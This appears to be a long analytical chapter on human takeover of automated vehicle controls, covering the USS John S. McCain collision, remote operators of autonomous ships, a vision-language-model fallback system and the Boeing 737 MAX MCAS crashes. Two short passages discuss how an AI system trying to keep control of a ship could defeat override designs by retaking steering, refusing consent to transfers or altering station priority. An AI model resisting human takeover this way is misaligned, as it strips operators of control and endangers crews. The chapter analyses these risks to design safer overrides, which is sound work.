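The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate operating procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also found that the design of the touch screens "increased the likelihood of the operator errors", but did not include this in its statement of probable cause.

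The U.S. Navy conceded in a public summary that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the executive officer, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering emergency. The chief petty officer who was responsible for training the others had received at most an hour of instruction. The lee helmsman and his supervisor had come from a cruiser with a different console, and the helmsman had steered the ship alone only six times.

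Better training would have needed better documents, though. The written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations. ProPublica's *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* reports that when reporters built a replica of the console, they found that the Navy's technical manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust in backup mode and never mentioned ganging. Training based on the manual could therefore have left out the two facts that the lee helmsman most needed.

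The 14 people on the bridge had slept an average of 4.9 hours in the previous day, and the lee helmsman reported no sleep at all the night before. The NTSB concluded that fatigue affected the crew's awareness and response. It may well explain why nobody worked out that the shafts were mismatched, but not why the crew misunderstood the button, because they already misunderstood it before they came to the bridge.

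The Navy maintained that the system had not played a major role. Destroyers had used it for years without a serious accident, but that is weak evidence that the design was safe, because an accidental transfer in open water would probably have caused only a few minutes' confusion. The case against the design is stronger. Training might have helped the crew to recover within three minutes, at night, in heavy traffic, but requiring the helmsman to confirm the transfer would probably have prevented the emergency, however tired or badly trained he was.

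In *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system steer in computer-assisted mode except in an emergency. That restores the need for the second sailor's consent, but it also makes routine steering depend on the software that Sanchez had learned to distrust. The recommendation is sound only if the Navy also makes the software reliable enough that captains don't switch it off.

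### The return to mechanical controls

In August 2019, officials announced that the Navy would replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones, starting in the summer of 2020. A few months later, Miller and colleagues described a more modest plan to fit physical throttles and simplified touch screens to new destroyers and 32 existing ones over seven years. The Navy chose Northrop Grumman, which had developed the original system, to do the work. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

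Physical throttles help with the mismatched shafts because a sailor can see and feel that two levers are in different positions. They don't stop steering from moving to another station, and the McCain's helm already had a physical wheel. The Navy relied mainly on instructions to address that problem. It sent every destroyer a warning about "inadvertent transfer of control" and later required captains to certify that their crews could move control between stations. It also told captains to assign steering and speed to different sailors whenever they used the system, which is what Sanchez had been trying to do.

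### When several stations can each take control

Only one station controlled the McCain's steering at any moment that night, so the ship would have satisfied the MASS Code's rule that control be exercised from one place at a time. But the crew did not all know which station had control, and they had no way to decide who should have it next.

Extra steering stations protect a ship against the loss of any one of them, but each also adds a place where control can go by accident and more people who may try to take over in an emergency. On the McCain, control went to the station where the red button had been pressed most recently. That rule works well when one person is trying to rescue the ship, but with two, the result depends on who presses last. A fixed ranking of stations would settle such conflicts but could give priority to a station that is damaged or in the wrong hands. Requiring consent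 from the other station prevents accidental transfers but fails if nobody there can answer.

One compromise would be to ask for consent and transfer control anyway if no reply came within a few seconds. Another station could then still take over the steering quickly if the bridge were destroyed. On the McCain, a request would have appeared on the helmsman's screen at 05:20:39, and even if he had ignored it, he would have had a clue to which station had taken the steering.

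The new controller should also start from the ship's current rudder angle, which engineers call a bumpless transfer. The McCain's rudders moved to the centre when the lee helm took over and hard left under aft steering, though nobody had decided to turn the ship in either case. In 2023, the rudder of the carrier BBC Africa swung hard to port as the crew moved the steering from the bridge wing to the centre helm. According to MarineLink, the ship struck a moored bulk carrier.

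These remedies depend on everyone at the controls wanting the same thing, as everyone on the McCain did. An AI system trying to keep control of a ship would defeat most of them. If any station could take the steering, the system could take it back as often as the crew did. If transfers needed consent, the system could refuse. A ranking of stations would work only if the system could neither change it nor issue commands from the top-ranked station.

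## Remote operators taking over from a ship's AI: how long it takes

The sailors on the USS John S. McCain were within reach of the right button and still took nearly two and a half minutes to regain effective control of the rudder. An operator ashore is in a worse position, because they may be looking at another ship when the alert sounds, cannot feel the ship turn, and depend on a radio link to see and steer. How long a takeover lasts under these conditions determines whether a human override can protect a particular ship. Knowing the duration would also put a figure on the "ample time" that the MASS Code calls for.

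### From the alert to effective control

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) calls the two modes in which shore operators work remote control and remote supervision. In remote control, the operator steers the ship continuously. In remote supervision, software steers while the operator monitors it and intervenes only when necessary. A takeover is a change from supervision to control, usually when something has gone wrong.

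Suppose an operator is supervising several harbour ferries when an alert sounds for one of them, which is approaching a buoy with a blue and white flag. The operator first has to notice the alert and turn to the right ferry, then understand the situation. Human factors researchers call this understanding situation awareness and divide it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. The operator might see the flag at once without knowing that it warns of divers, or know that and still misjudge whether the ferry will pass over them.

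Then the operator has to decide whether to intervene, because the software may already be dealing with the problem and a hasty takeover could make it worse. To take authority, the operator next moves a joystick or presses a button and checks that the transfer has worked. Finally, the operator has to steer the ferry onto a safe course, allowing for its speed and any delay in the link.

A better joystick shortens only $T_{\text{transfer}}$ in the inequality for a successful override, which here is the time spent taking authority and steering. A better joystick would not have corrected the wrong diagnosis on the McCain. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 100 studies and found that operators' unsafe actions cluster in handovers and emergencies.

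### Takeover times in experiments and surveys

Shyshova and colleagues published the first experimental results for highly automated inland vessels in 2024. According to *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), these results suggest that designers should expect takeovers to last more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A ship at 12 knots travels about 120 metres in 20 seconds, which on a river may be most of the distance to the next bridge or oncoming barge. A designer would also need to know how long the slowest operators take, since a safety margin based on a typical takeover is too short for anyone slower.

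In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) fixed the time available and looked at how well people used it. Their 32 participants were experienced video gamers or trained navigators. Each watched one or three simulated ships for 5 or 30 minutes, with or without a decision support system, and had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with each of two critical events. In the first, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the second, the participant had to detect the problem and take control unprompted.

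Participants did worse with three ships than with one, worse with 20 seconds than with 60, and worse without decision support. The effect of time is consistent with the inland-vessel results, because a 20-second window is too short if a takeover takes more than 20 seconds. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had only minor effects on performance. Neither gamers nor navigators did better overall, so experience at sea gave no clear advantage in a short intervention on a screen. But a master also has to plan voyages, judge weather and manage emergencies that last for hours, so this result doesn't justify staffing a remote operations centre with gamers.

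The handover always came first, so participants had practice by the time they had to detect a problem themselves. The difference between the two results is therefore not a clean measure of how much an automatic alert helps. The experiment also had five factors with two settings each, which gives 32 combinations, as many as there were participants. This made it better suited to measuring each factor's average effect than how the factors interact, such as whether a third ship does more harm when time is short.

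Estimates for conventional ships are longer. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) surveyed seafarers about how long a takeover takes and whether this depends on their experience, traffic, weather and fatigue. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, getting to the controls, regaining situation awareness and responding can take minutes. The time budget, or the time available before a hazard becomes critical, was also several minutes and varied widely. These are seafarers' estimates and may be quite inaccurate. But if the time needed and the time available are similar and both vary a lot, some takeovers will come too late even where the average one succeeds.

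A remote operator at a desk does not have to walk to the bridge, but may still have to walk to another station. In the NTNU set-up, a supervisor who wants to steer moves to a separate station that has a joystick.

Most of the expected savings from remote operation depend on one person supervising several ships. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could do this reliably under realistic conditions, and they say current centres mostly have one operator per vessel.

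Simulator experiments are better for comparing arrangements than for predicting how long a real takeover will last. A volunteer in an experiment knows that something will probably happen within the half hour. A supervisor of reliable ships might work watches of several hours for weeks without intervening, and could be slower to believe an alert. But a professional would know the equipment, while most volunteers are using it for the first time. A real takeover could therefore be slower or faster than a simulated one.

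Such small samples are also likely to miss rare failures. If one takeover in 200 failed completely, for example because the operator steered the wrong ship, there would be about a 73 per cent chance that none of the 64 interventions in the NTNU experiment would fail this way, but a company with a large fleet would eventually have such a failure.

### A second AI for the time in between

If people cannot take over much faster, the ship has to remain safe for longer without them, which means increasing $T_{\text{harm}}$. The simplest way is to stop, but a boat that stops next to a fire or in a shipping lane may still be in danger. Conventional collision-avoidance software can steer clear of obstacles, but it works with positions and speeds, so it treats a flag on a buoy as a small object to avoid and cannot infer that there may be people under the water nearby.

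Christensen and colleagues used a vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and produces text, to choose a manoeuvre for this interval. They designed their system, Semantic Lookout, around a 2024 draft of the MASS Code.

1. A monitoring program compares what the camera shows with ordinary scenes and raises an alert if the difference is large enough.
2. The system takes a single picture from the forward camera, and an image-recognition program marks every pixel as water or not water.
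3. The system draws straight paths ahead of the bow and discards any that leave the water or pass within 40 pixels of something else. It keeps up to 15 of the rest, spread across the picture, and numbers them. The number 0 stands for holding position.
4. The vision-language model receives the numbered picture with an instruction to be cautious. It returns one number, along with a few words on what is ahead, why it matters and what to do.
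5. The control system fixes the chosen path to geographic coordinates, so that it stays in place if the boat has drifted in the meantime, and follows it at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

The system chooses a path once and does not revise it, and it never changes the voyage plan. If the model does not respond in time, returns unreadable output or has no safe path to choose from, the boat holds its position and the system notifies the operator.

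A safety margin measured in pixels is crude, because 40 pixels may be a large distance near the horizon and a very small one next to the hull. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding radar or another sensor that measures range.

AI models also generate the alert in the first step. One describes the camera picture in a sentence, and another turns the sentence into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences have similar lists. The program compares this list with those for 1,000 sentences describing ordinary scenes and raises an alert if even the closest match is too different. In a small test, it caught all ten artificially created hazards and raised false alarms on about 4 per cent of ordinary pictures. The program checks a new picture every one or two seconds, so if the errors were independent, an operator would get a false alarm from each ship every 25 to 50 seconds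 on average. Consecutive pictures resemble each other, so real false alarms would probably be fewer and longer, but a supervisor of several ferries could still learn to ignore them.

### How the joystick takes over

The operator can use the joystick at any time. The boat's control software then combines the operator's command with the autonomous one:

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\alpha)\,\tau_h$$

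Here $\tau_m$ is the force the autonomous system commands, $\tau_h$ is the force the operator commands, and $\tau_d$ is the combined command, which the software divides among the thrusters. While the operator holds the joystick away from its centre, $\alpha$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a set transition time. When $\alpha$ reaches 1, the operator has full control.

At the first touch, when $\alpha$ is 0, the thrusters receive the full autonomous command and half of the operator's. The operator's command therefore has some effect immediately, but the autonomous command fades out only gradually. If the two commands are equal and opposite, the autonomous one prevails until $\alpha$ reaches one third. An operator who commands more than twice as much force prevails from the start, which should be easy when the autonomous system is moving the boat at only 1 knot. This would be impossible on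 a ship whose software was using full power, and the length of the transition would matter much more.

The same mechanism works in reverse when the operator lets go of the joystick. The boat remains under manual control for one transition time, then gradually returns to autonomous control. This protects a boat whose link fails during a takeover, but an operator who lets go to think could also give control back to the software unintentionally. Five people tried the system and told the researchers what they needed from the display. One of the main findings was that it should always show who has authority and announce every change.

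The joystick works independently of the vision-language model, so the operator can still use it if the model crashes or chooses badly. However, it depends on the radio link and the software that combines the commands, and a fault in either could block the operator. Meeting the final Code's call for an override independent of the navigation system would probably require another channel.

The model can only select a number from 0 to 15 and write three short phrases, and it cannot disable the joystick. These limits would reduce the damage from a model that was trying to keep control, although nobody tested one. The phrases are more of a concern, because the operator reads them while deciding what to do. Christensen and colleagues found that answers which missed the hazard altogether sometimes still recommended slowing down or keeping clear, so sensible advice was poor evidence that the model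 had recognised the danger.

### Four tests in a harbour

The first test measured how well models understood 40 harbour scenes taken from milliAmpere1, a five-metre research boat. Ten scenes contained a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a warning sign. The researchers used an image generator to add the fires and signs to photographs. Another AI model compared each answer with a description written by people and scored it from 0 to 1, with half the score for recognising the hazard and the rest for explaining the danger and proposing a suitable action.

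OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 0.87, but needed about a minute per picture at its highest reasoning setting. It did equally well in 30 seconds at a medium setting, and the older GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in less than six seconds. The models were good at fires and signs and poor at diver's flags, which are small and probably rare in their training data. Of the answers about flags, 64 per cent were in the worst quarter overall, compared with 1 per cent of those about fires. Newer models may well do better, but the 2025 models failed in the cases where software that only measures distances needs the most help.

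In the second test, at least 11 people looked at each scene and marked which of the numbered choices were acceptable and which was best. A choice counted as acceptable if at least 60 per cent of them marked it that way, and up to three choices could count as best. The researchers ran the models three times on each scene and took the majority choice.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Time to choose |
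|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning setting | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning setting | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The better version of GPT-5 beat the fixed rules, but with only 40 scenes, the margins of error overlap. On the stricter measure, it chose one of the best options in 19 scenes, compared with 15 for a boat that always held its position. In about a third of the scenes, GPT-5 chose something that most people would not have accepted. A poor choice of path reduces $T_{\text{harm}}$, which would leave the operator less time than if the boat had stopped.

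Across the first two tests, describing a hazard and recommending caution proved much easier than picking a particular path past it. A model's good explanation of a scene is therefore weak evidence that it can steer through one.

For the third test, the researchers simulated the boat's movement in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the path chosen by GPT-5 had taken the boat an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while continuing straight ahead had brought it 4.3 metres closer. The average gain over stopping was small, given that a boat at 1 knot can cover about 31 metres in a minute, and most of the gain came in the second half-minute. In the best case, the boat got 19.5 metres further away. The choice of path seems to matter a lot in a few situations and very little in the rest.

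The calculation also starts when the boat sets off, so it leaves out the 16 seconds that GPT-5 takes to choose. The researchers assumed that the boat was at rest when the alert sounded, which makes the wait harmless. But a ship moving at 12 knots would travel about 100 metres before it received any instruction, and the picture the model was using would be out of date.

In the fourth test, on the water, five people who had never steered a boat remotely took over from the system near a buoy with a diver's flag. All five identified the problem at least partly, took control safely and brought the boat to the dock. The test showed that the parts worked together on a real boat, but with only five people, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence).

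The study also did not measure takeover time. The researchers raised the alert by hand and told participants beforehand that they would have to take over. They brought each participant to the controls only after the model had chosen a path and the boat had begun to follow it. Participants therefore missed the start of the interval the system is meant to cover, including the roughly 30 seconds GPT-5 needed at the setting used that day. An operator who was already at the controls and needed 20 seconds would have finished taking over before the model answered. With a model that answers in six or seven seconds, the system would have time to help that operator a little, and could help considerably if the operator needed minutes. Christensen and colleagues recommend a fast model that reassesses the scene repeatedly and a slower one for when there is time, but they did not test that combination.

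Both the alert and the choice of path relied on models running on their developers' servers. If the boat lost its data connection, it would lose the operator, the vision-language model and the alert together, in a common-cause failure. The researchers propose trying smaller models that could run on board, which would remove this weakness if they were good enough. In another approach, a simple controller overrides the AI controller automatically, without waiting for a person.

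### Accidents with uncrewed boats

A boat that holds its position can still be hit. The NTNU system held position by default whenever the model failed to respond, and this is an obvious fallback for any small boat. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes an accident on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024. A 16-foot research boat was holding position about five nautical miles offshore, in an area popular with motorboats, while its pilot supervised it from home with its navigation cameras switched off. A 45-foot motorboat travelling at about 20 knots ran over the research boat and destroyed it. The man at the motorboat's helm had minor injuries.

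The NTSB found that nobody had adequately monitored the research boat while it was in "hold mode" and that it had no proper lookout. The cameras were off, so the pilot had little chance of seeing the motorboat and the takeover could not begin. Simulator studies of reaction times would not have predicted this, because experimenters make sure participants have a working display and are looking at it.

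Even working cameras might not have been enough. At 20 knots, the motorboat covered more than 200 metres every 20 seconds, so a pilot with a typical takeover time would have had to notice it from further away than that to have time to move. The NTSB put much of the blame on how hard the research boat was to see, with a foot of freeboard in three-foot waves. *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026) reports that the NTSB issued six recommendations in October 2026 on making such boats easier to detect and safer to operate.

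The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats off California in the summer of 2025. In the July accident, which Reuters revealed that August, one boat stalled during a test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second boat hit it, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the stalled boat appears to be a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), made by BlackSea Technologies. The GARC seemed to continue on course after the impact.

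None of these accounts mentions an attempt to stop the GARC. Perhaps nobody tried because everyone was busy with the stalled boat, which would fit the NTNU finding that people do worse when they supervise several vessels. Or someone may have sent an order that came too late or never arrived. An unnamed person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. If that is correct, and if an order to stop had to pass through the same external software, the override could have failed along with the controller. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. The Navy has continued to use the GARC. *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (Barrett, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Navy confirmed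 the boat's first live-fire exercise.

The earlier accident happened on 23 June 2025, while a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour. According to a Navy statement in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the drone boat received an "inadvertent command" that started its engine. It accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. The Maritime Executive attributes the command to a person, but the Navy did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault caused it.

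The captain of the support boat was closest to the danger, but nothing in these accounts suggests that he could control the drone's engine. A remote operator could in principle have stopped the engine, but a boat under tow is so close to the one ahead that the operator probably had only a few seconds to act, far less than the 20 seconds a takeover can take in a simplified test. The more reliable safeguard for a tow is to disconnect the engine from its controls or power before leaving the dock, so that a mistaken command has no effect.

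## The Boeing 737 MAX: three flights with the same fault and the same cutout switches

Disconnecting the engine makes a towed boat safe because nobody needs the engine during the tow, but an airliner's pilots still need the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, after they disconnect a computer that was moving it the wrong way. In 2018 and 2019, false sensor readings on three Boeing 737 MAX 8s triggered an automatic function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser the wrong way. All three aircraft had switches that could stop MCAS. The first crew used them and landed, the second never used them and crashed, and the third used them but still crashed.

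### What MCAS did

A pilot raises or lowers the nose with the control column, which moves the elevators, the hinged flaps on the back of the stabiliser. The whole stabiliser can also tilt. Pilots "trim" the aircraft by adjusting this tilt until they can hold the nose steady without pushing or pulling on the column.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, was already steep. If this angle becomes too steep, the wings stall. Boeing added MCAS to tilt the stabiliser and bring the nose down. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee on the first crash, Boeing also needed MCAS to make the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

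MCAS was a fixed control function, not an AI, and it did not learn or plan. It acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps up and the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold. It relied on one sensor at a time. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack vane on each side of the nose, but MCAS ran in one of two flight computers at a time, and each computer used the vane on its own side. The computers alternated between flights, starting with the left one whenever the aircraft was powered up.

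The pilots could override MCAS with the electric trim switches on the control wheels, which moved the stabiliser back. If the sensor reading was still high, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The pilots could also move either of the two cutout switches between the seats to "cutout", which removed power from the motor that tilted the stabiliser. They then had to tilt it by turning a trim wheel by hand.

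On other 737s, pilots have a third remedy: pulling the column back stops the stabiliser from trimming nose down. MCAS had to trim nose down while a pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this interlock whenever MCAS was active. The flight manuals and training did not mention MCAS, so pilots had no way of knowing about the change.

The false reading from the left vane also set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display. It made the column heavier too, because the aircraft adds resistance when the angle of attack seems dangerously high. This was a common-cause failure, because one bad sensor both triggered the unwanted commands and made them harder for the pilots to diagnose and resist.

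### 28 October 2018: the crew that landed

Lion Air flight 043 flew from Denpasar, on Bali, to Jakarta. An engineer in Denpasar had replaced the left vane that day, but the replacement read about 21 degrees too high. The stick shaker started as the aircraft took off, and warnings of conflicting airspeeds and altitudes followed. The captain kept the aircraft climbing, handed control to the first officer, and compared the instruments. He concluded that his own were wrong.

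Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The first officer trimmed it back up, but MCAS kept reactivating, and he complained that the column was too heavy to hold back. An off-duty pilot in the observer's seat warned that the aircraft was diving. According to Leeham News' *Indonesian authorities release preliminary Lion Air crash report*, the captain was free to watch the trim because he had handed over control. He saw it running nose down and stopping when the first officer used his switch.

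The captain then used the cutout switches to cut power to the trim motor. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a US study of how Boeing and its regulator had certified MCAS, reports that he later switched the motor back on and the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again and left it off. Reconnecting the motor was risky, but it confirmed that the trim system was causing the dives. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the roughly 90-minute flight, with the stick shaker still going, and landed safely.

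The captain recorded the airspeed, altitude and control-feel warnings in the aircraft's log, but not the stick shaker or his use of the cutout switches, which someone had returned to normal after landing. In an online safety report, he mentioned that the trim had run in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged that report at about 08:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed with a new crew.

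A warning that the two vanes disagreed might have led the engineers to the faulty one. Boeing had meant this warning to be standard, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. KNKT thought the crew would most likely have reported the warning if they had seen it, and the repair procedure for it would have told an engineer to check the vane's readings.

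### 29 October 2018: the crew that never used the cutout

Lion Air 610 left Jakarta at 06:20 with 189 people on board. The captain and first officer saw much the same warnings as the previous crew but did not know what that crew had learned. The captain asked the first officer to carry out the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer did not, and he did not find the checklist until 06:25.

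At 06:22:33, the flaps finished retracting and MCAS moved the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. One unit is one degree, and lower numbers mean more nose-down trim. The captain asked for the flaps to be partly extended again and trimmed the nose up. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so extending them should have kept it off, but the crew had no reason to make the connection. They retracted the flaps again less than three minutes later, and MCAS resumed.

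From then until the end of the flight, the recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. MCAS moved the stabiliser faster than they could. At about 06:25:40, for example, it trimmed the nose down at roughly 0.25 units per second and the captain trimmed it back up at 0.2, so he had to hold his switch for longer than MCAS had run to undo the movement. He managed this for more than five minutes. Meanwhile, the first officer was reading the airspeed checklist and answering an air traffic controller, who issued eight heading changes after hearing that the aircraft had a flight control problem.

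At 06:30:48, the captain asked the first officer to take over but did not mention how much he had been trimming. Six seconds later, the first officer said that he had control, and the recording ended exactly a minute after that.

| MCAS activation | Nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim in response | Lowest recorded position | Pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 units | Not given |
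| 06:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds in two presses | 2.9 units | 29 kg |
| 06:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units | 37 kg |
| 06:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units | 42 kg |

In these four activations, MCAS trimmed the nose down for 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed it up for ten. He pulled harder and harder on the column, but the elevators could not make up the difference. KNKT noted that earlier training records showed he had difficulty handling aircraft, which may explain why he trimmed less than the captain. But even the captain's method would have worked only as long as someone kept it up.

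Each time the captain fully trimmed the aircraft, he effectively reset $T_{\text{harm}}$, the time left to prevent a crash. The crew had several minutes in which the cutout would probably have saved them, but they used that time on a checklist for a different problem. When the captain handed over the controls, he did not mention the repeated trimming that had kept the aircraft flying.

### 10 March 2019: the crew that used the cutout and crashed

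Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019), Ethiopia's preliminary report, puts the accident at 05:44 UTC (08:44 local time). Shortly after take-off, the left vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right vane's. The captain's stick shaker started, and his instruments showed a lower airspeed and altitude than the first officer's.

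After the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disengaged, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain began to trim up, but he reversed only part of the movement. MCAS activated again about five seconds after he stopped. This time he reversed all of the new movement, but the uncorrected part of the first one still held the nose down. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches and used them soon afterwards.

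The switches did stop MCAS. KNKT's summary of the preliminary report lists four automatic nose-down commands but only three movements of the stabiliser, as one would expect if one command came while the motor had no power. But the motor had stopped with the stabiliser in the wrong position, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. They tried the manual trim, but it did not work.

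The most likely reason is the force of the air on the tail, which rises with the square of airspeed and so is about twice as great at 1.4 times the speed. Pulling the column back adds to the load on the mechanism that tilts the stabiliser, so the pilots were making the trim wheel harder to turn by holding the nose up.

About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder showed two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, and the stabiliser moved in response. The NTSB inferred that the cutout switches were no longer in the cutout position. The crew presumably wanted the motor's help, but they could not use it without reconnecting MCAS. Five seconds after the second input, MCAS trimmed the nose down again and the aircraft began its final dive.

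### One motor for the pilots and the computer

| | Lion Air 043 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between the vanes | About 21° | About 21° | About 59° |
| Electric trim against MCAS | Reversed several activations | Reversed all but the last few | Reversed the first partly and the second fully |
| Cutout switches | Used and, after one test, left off | Not used | Used, then apparently switched back |
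| Trim wheel after cutout | Worked | Does not apply | Did not work |
| Outcome | Landed | 189 people killed | 157 people killed |

The pilots' trim switches and the automatic systems sent commands through separate circuits to the same electric motor. The cutout switches removed power from that motor. This made them highly independent of MCAS, since no software fault could keep the motor running without power. However, pilots who used them to stop MCAS also lost their own electric trim.

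A switch that cut only the automatic circuit would have let the Ethiopian crew disconnect MCAS and then trim the nose up with the motor. But it would not have helped if a pilot's trim switch had jammed or a wiring fault had set the motor running. Cutting the motor's power works against all of these faults, and the crew don't need to know which one they have, but they then have to trim without the motor.

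Cutting power to a ship's steering gear has the same drawback, and if the rudder is hard over at the time, it may stay there.

Disconnecting a controller is therefore only part of a takeover. On Ethiopian 302, the crew stopped MCAS from moving the stabiliser by cutting power to its motor, but they could not move it themselves until they reconnected the motor, which also let MCAS move it again. The order of the steps also mattered. If they had used the motor to trim the aircraft fully before cutting its power, they would have needed little strength to fly it, and the manual trim wheel would probably have turned.

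One crash with working cutout switches shows that a disconnect switch does not guarantee recovery. Three flights are too few to show how often crews would recover with one, or how much each difference between the flights mattered. The Lion Air crew that landed had an extra pilot in the cockpit and had talked to the engineer about the new vane. The Ethiopian crew flew after regulators had warned about the fault, but with a much larger sensor error. MCAS kept reactivating because of a five-second timer, not because it was trying to keep control, and the pilots could always override it with the trim switches.

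### The three-second pilot

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not. Following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that a crew would respond to a change in flight condition within three seconds. It also assumed that pilots would easily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement, could counter it with the column alone, would promptly trim away the extra force, and would use the cutout switches if the movement continued.

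On the two flights that crashed, the captains first used their electric trim about 11 and 12 seconds after MCAS started to move the stabiliser. They may have pulled on the column sooner. Both reacted quickly compared with takeover times at sea, but MCAS had finished its first movement before either captain began to trim. At the rate recorded on Lion Air 610, a pilot who started to reverse the movement after three seconds would have had to undo about 0.7 degrees instead of 2.3.

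The assumption about timing affected how thoroughly Boeing analysed the system. Boeing classed an unwanted activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out the detailed analyses that trace how a single fault, such as a bad vane, spreads through an aircraft. KNKT also found that Boeing's simulator tests covered an MCAS movement of only 0.6 degrees, the original limit, although Boeing later raised it to 2.5 degrees at low speed. NTSB notes that pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator after Boeing expanded MCAS. Both accounts could be right if the new tests did not run to the full 2.5 degrees.

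The engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because pilots would trim each one out. On Lion Air 610, the captain did trim out each activation for several minutes, but this took up his attention and he could not successfully hand the task over.

Similarly, the FAA's guidance on control forces treated high forces as short-lived, on the assumption that a pilot would act immediately to remove them. A manufacturer following the guidance could therefore ignore the strain of holding a heavy column for minutes, which a pilot faces if the forces are not removed.

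The NTSB mainly criticised Boeing for simulating the stabiliser's movement but not the failure that caused it. The test pilots felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn, but their control column did not shake and their airspeed and altitude readings did not conflict. On the real flights, those warnings appeared before MCAS activated and pointed to other checklists. None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed.

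The trim wheel's movement was also ambiguous, because it often turns by itself during a normal climb as another automatic function adjusts the stabiliser for speed. The captain of Lion Air 043 thought this function was running the wrong way. Boeing expected crews to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. Trimming against MCAS was the right first response, but it broke the movement into short bursts, which may have made the fault harder to identify.

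In Boeing's defence, it followed the regulator's guidance and used the same assumptions for all its models. The cutout procedure also saved Lion Air 043, but the crew used it only after MCAS had activated several times and a third pilot had warned them. Their success therefore doesn't show that an ordinary two-person crew would use it in time.

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA included requiring manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure and developing better methods for checking assumptions about pilots. In *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, NTSB chairman Sumwalt (2019) told the US Senate that the certification process needed improvement because the FAA was still using it for other aircraft. A flag state approving an autonomous ship could check for similar mistaken assumptions about operators by testing them with the whole failure,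 including misleading alarms, instead of a clearly labelled request to take over.

### Could the Ethiopian crew have recovered?

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in December 2022. The report's statement of probable cause, which appears in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, attributes the crash to repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS and describes MCAS's activation as "unrecoverable". The statement does not include the crew's actions.

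The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its comments on the draft report because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final version (NTSB, 2022). It later challenged several of the findings and repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). According to Flightradar24's *ethiopian 302 final report*, France's accident investigators also took the unusual step of publishing separate comments.

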